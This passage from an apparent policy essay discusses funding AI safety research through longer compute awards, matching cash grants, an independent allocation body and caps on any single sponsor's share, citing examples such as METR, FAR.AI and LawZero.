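Longer awards are the simplest improvement. With three guaranteed years, a team could offer its engineers proper contracts and start studies whose results might embarrass the sponsor. But private computing has been growing about 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate a fixed number of hours would shrink to about a twentieth of its original size relative to the industry after three years. A long award would therefore need to grow every year or let the team move to newer machines. Government payment for the whole period in advance would also help, because a later parliament can cut promised funding more easily than it can take back money already in a trust.

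Cash would solve the problem of salaries. If compute makes up a share *c* of an organisation's costs, each dollar of free compute needs

(1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

dollars of other money alongside it. For a lab like Anthropic, with compute at 55% of its costs, that is about 80 cents. For METR it is at least a dollar, and for MIRI about four. Britain's ordinary access routes provide no cash, and the prize in the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge came to roughly three or four cents per dollar of compute. The recipient could raise the rest elsewhere, which has the advantage of giving it a second sponsor. If the same government provides both, the researchers get paid, but the lab becomes more dependent on it.

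An independent body could allocate the supercomputer time. Its members might serve long, overlapping terms and come from research, civilian agencies and the legislature, so that no minister could replace them all at once. Leicht recommends a similar division of power over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations. The body could judge proposals by their value to safety, as the Center for AI Safety does, and check whether a lab had cut its own safety compute after an award. It would need staff who understand the experiments but do not work for the labs. The NAIRR Pilot's matching committee, by contrast, includes the companies that donate. Because the government would still set the total budget, the body would protect individual projects better than the programme as a whole.

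Safety nonprofits already limit how much they take from companies. The safety research nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *We are committed to transparency* that it gets at most 10% of its annual revenue from for-profit AI developers and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. METR takes no payment for evaluating companies' models. It accepts donations from individual lab employees only if those donations make up less than half of its funding and do not come from senior decision-makers.

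A similar cap on government support would suit small groups, but it would prevent any single country from fully replacing a lab's commercial revenue. Even a generous limit of 50% from any one government would be too low for a lab like Anthropic, whose compute accounts for 55% of its costs, so several governments would have to share the cost. LawZero has begun this way on a small scale. Canada and Germany have promised it roughly equal amounts, so if one withdrew, the lab would still have the other half.
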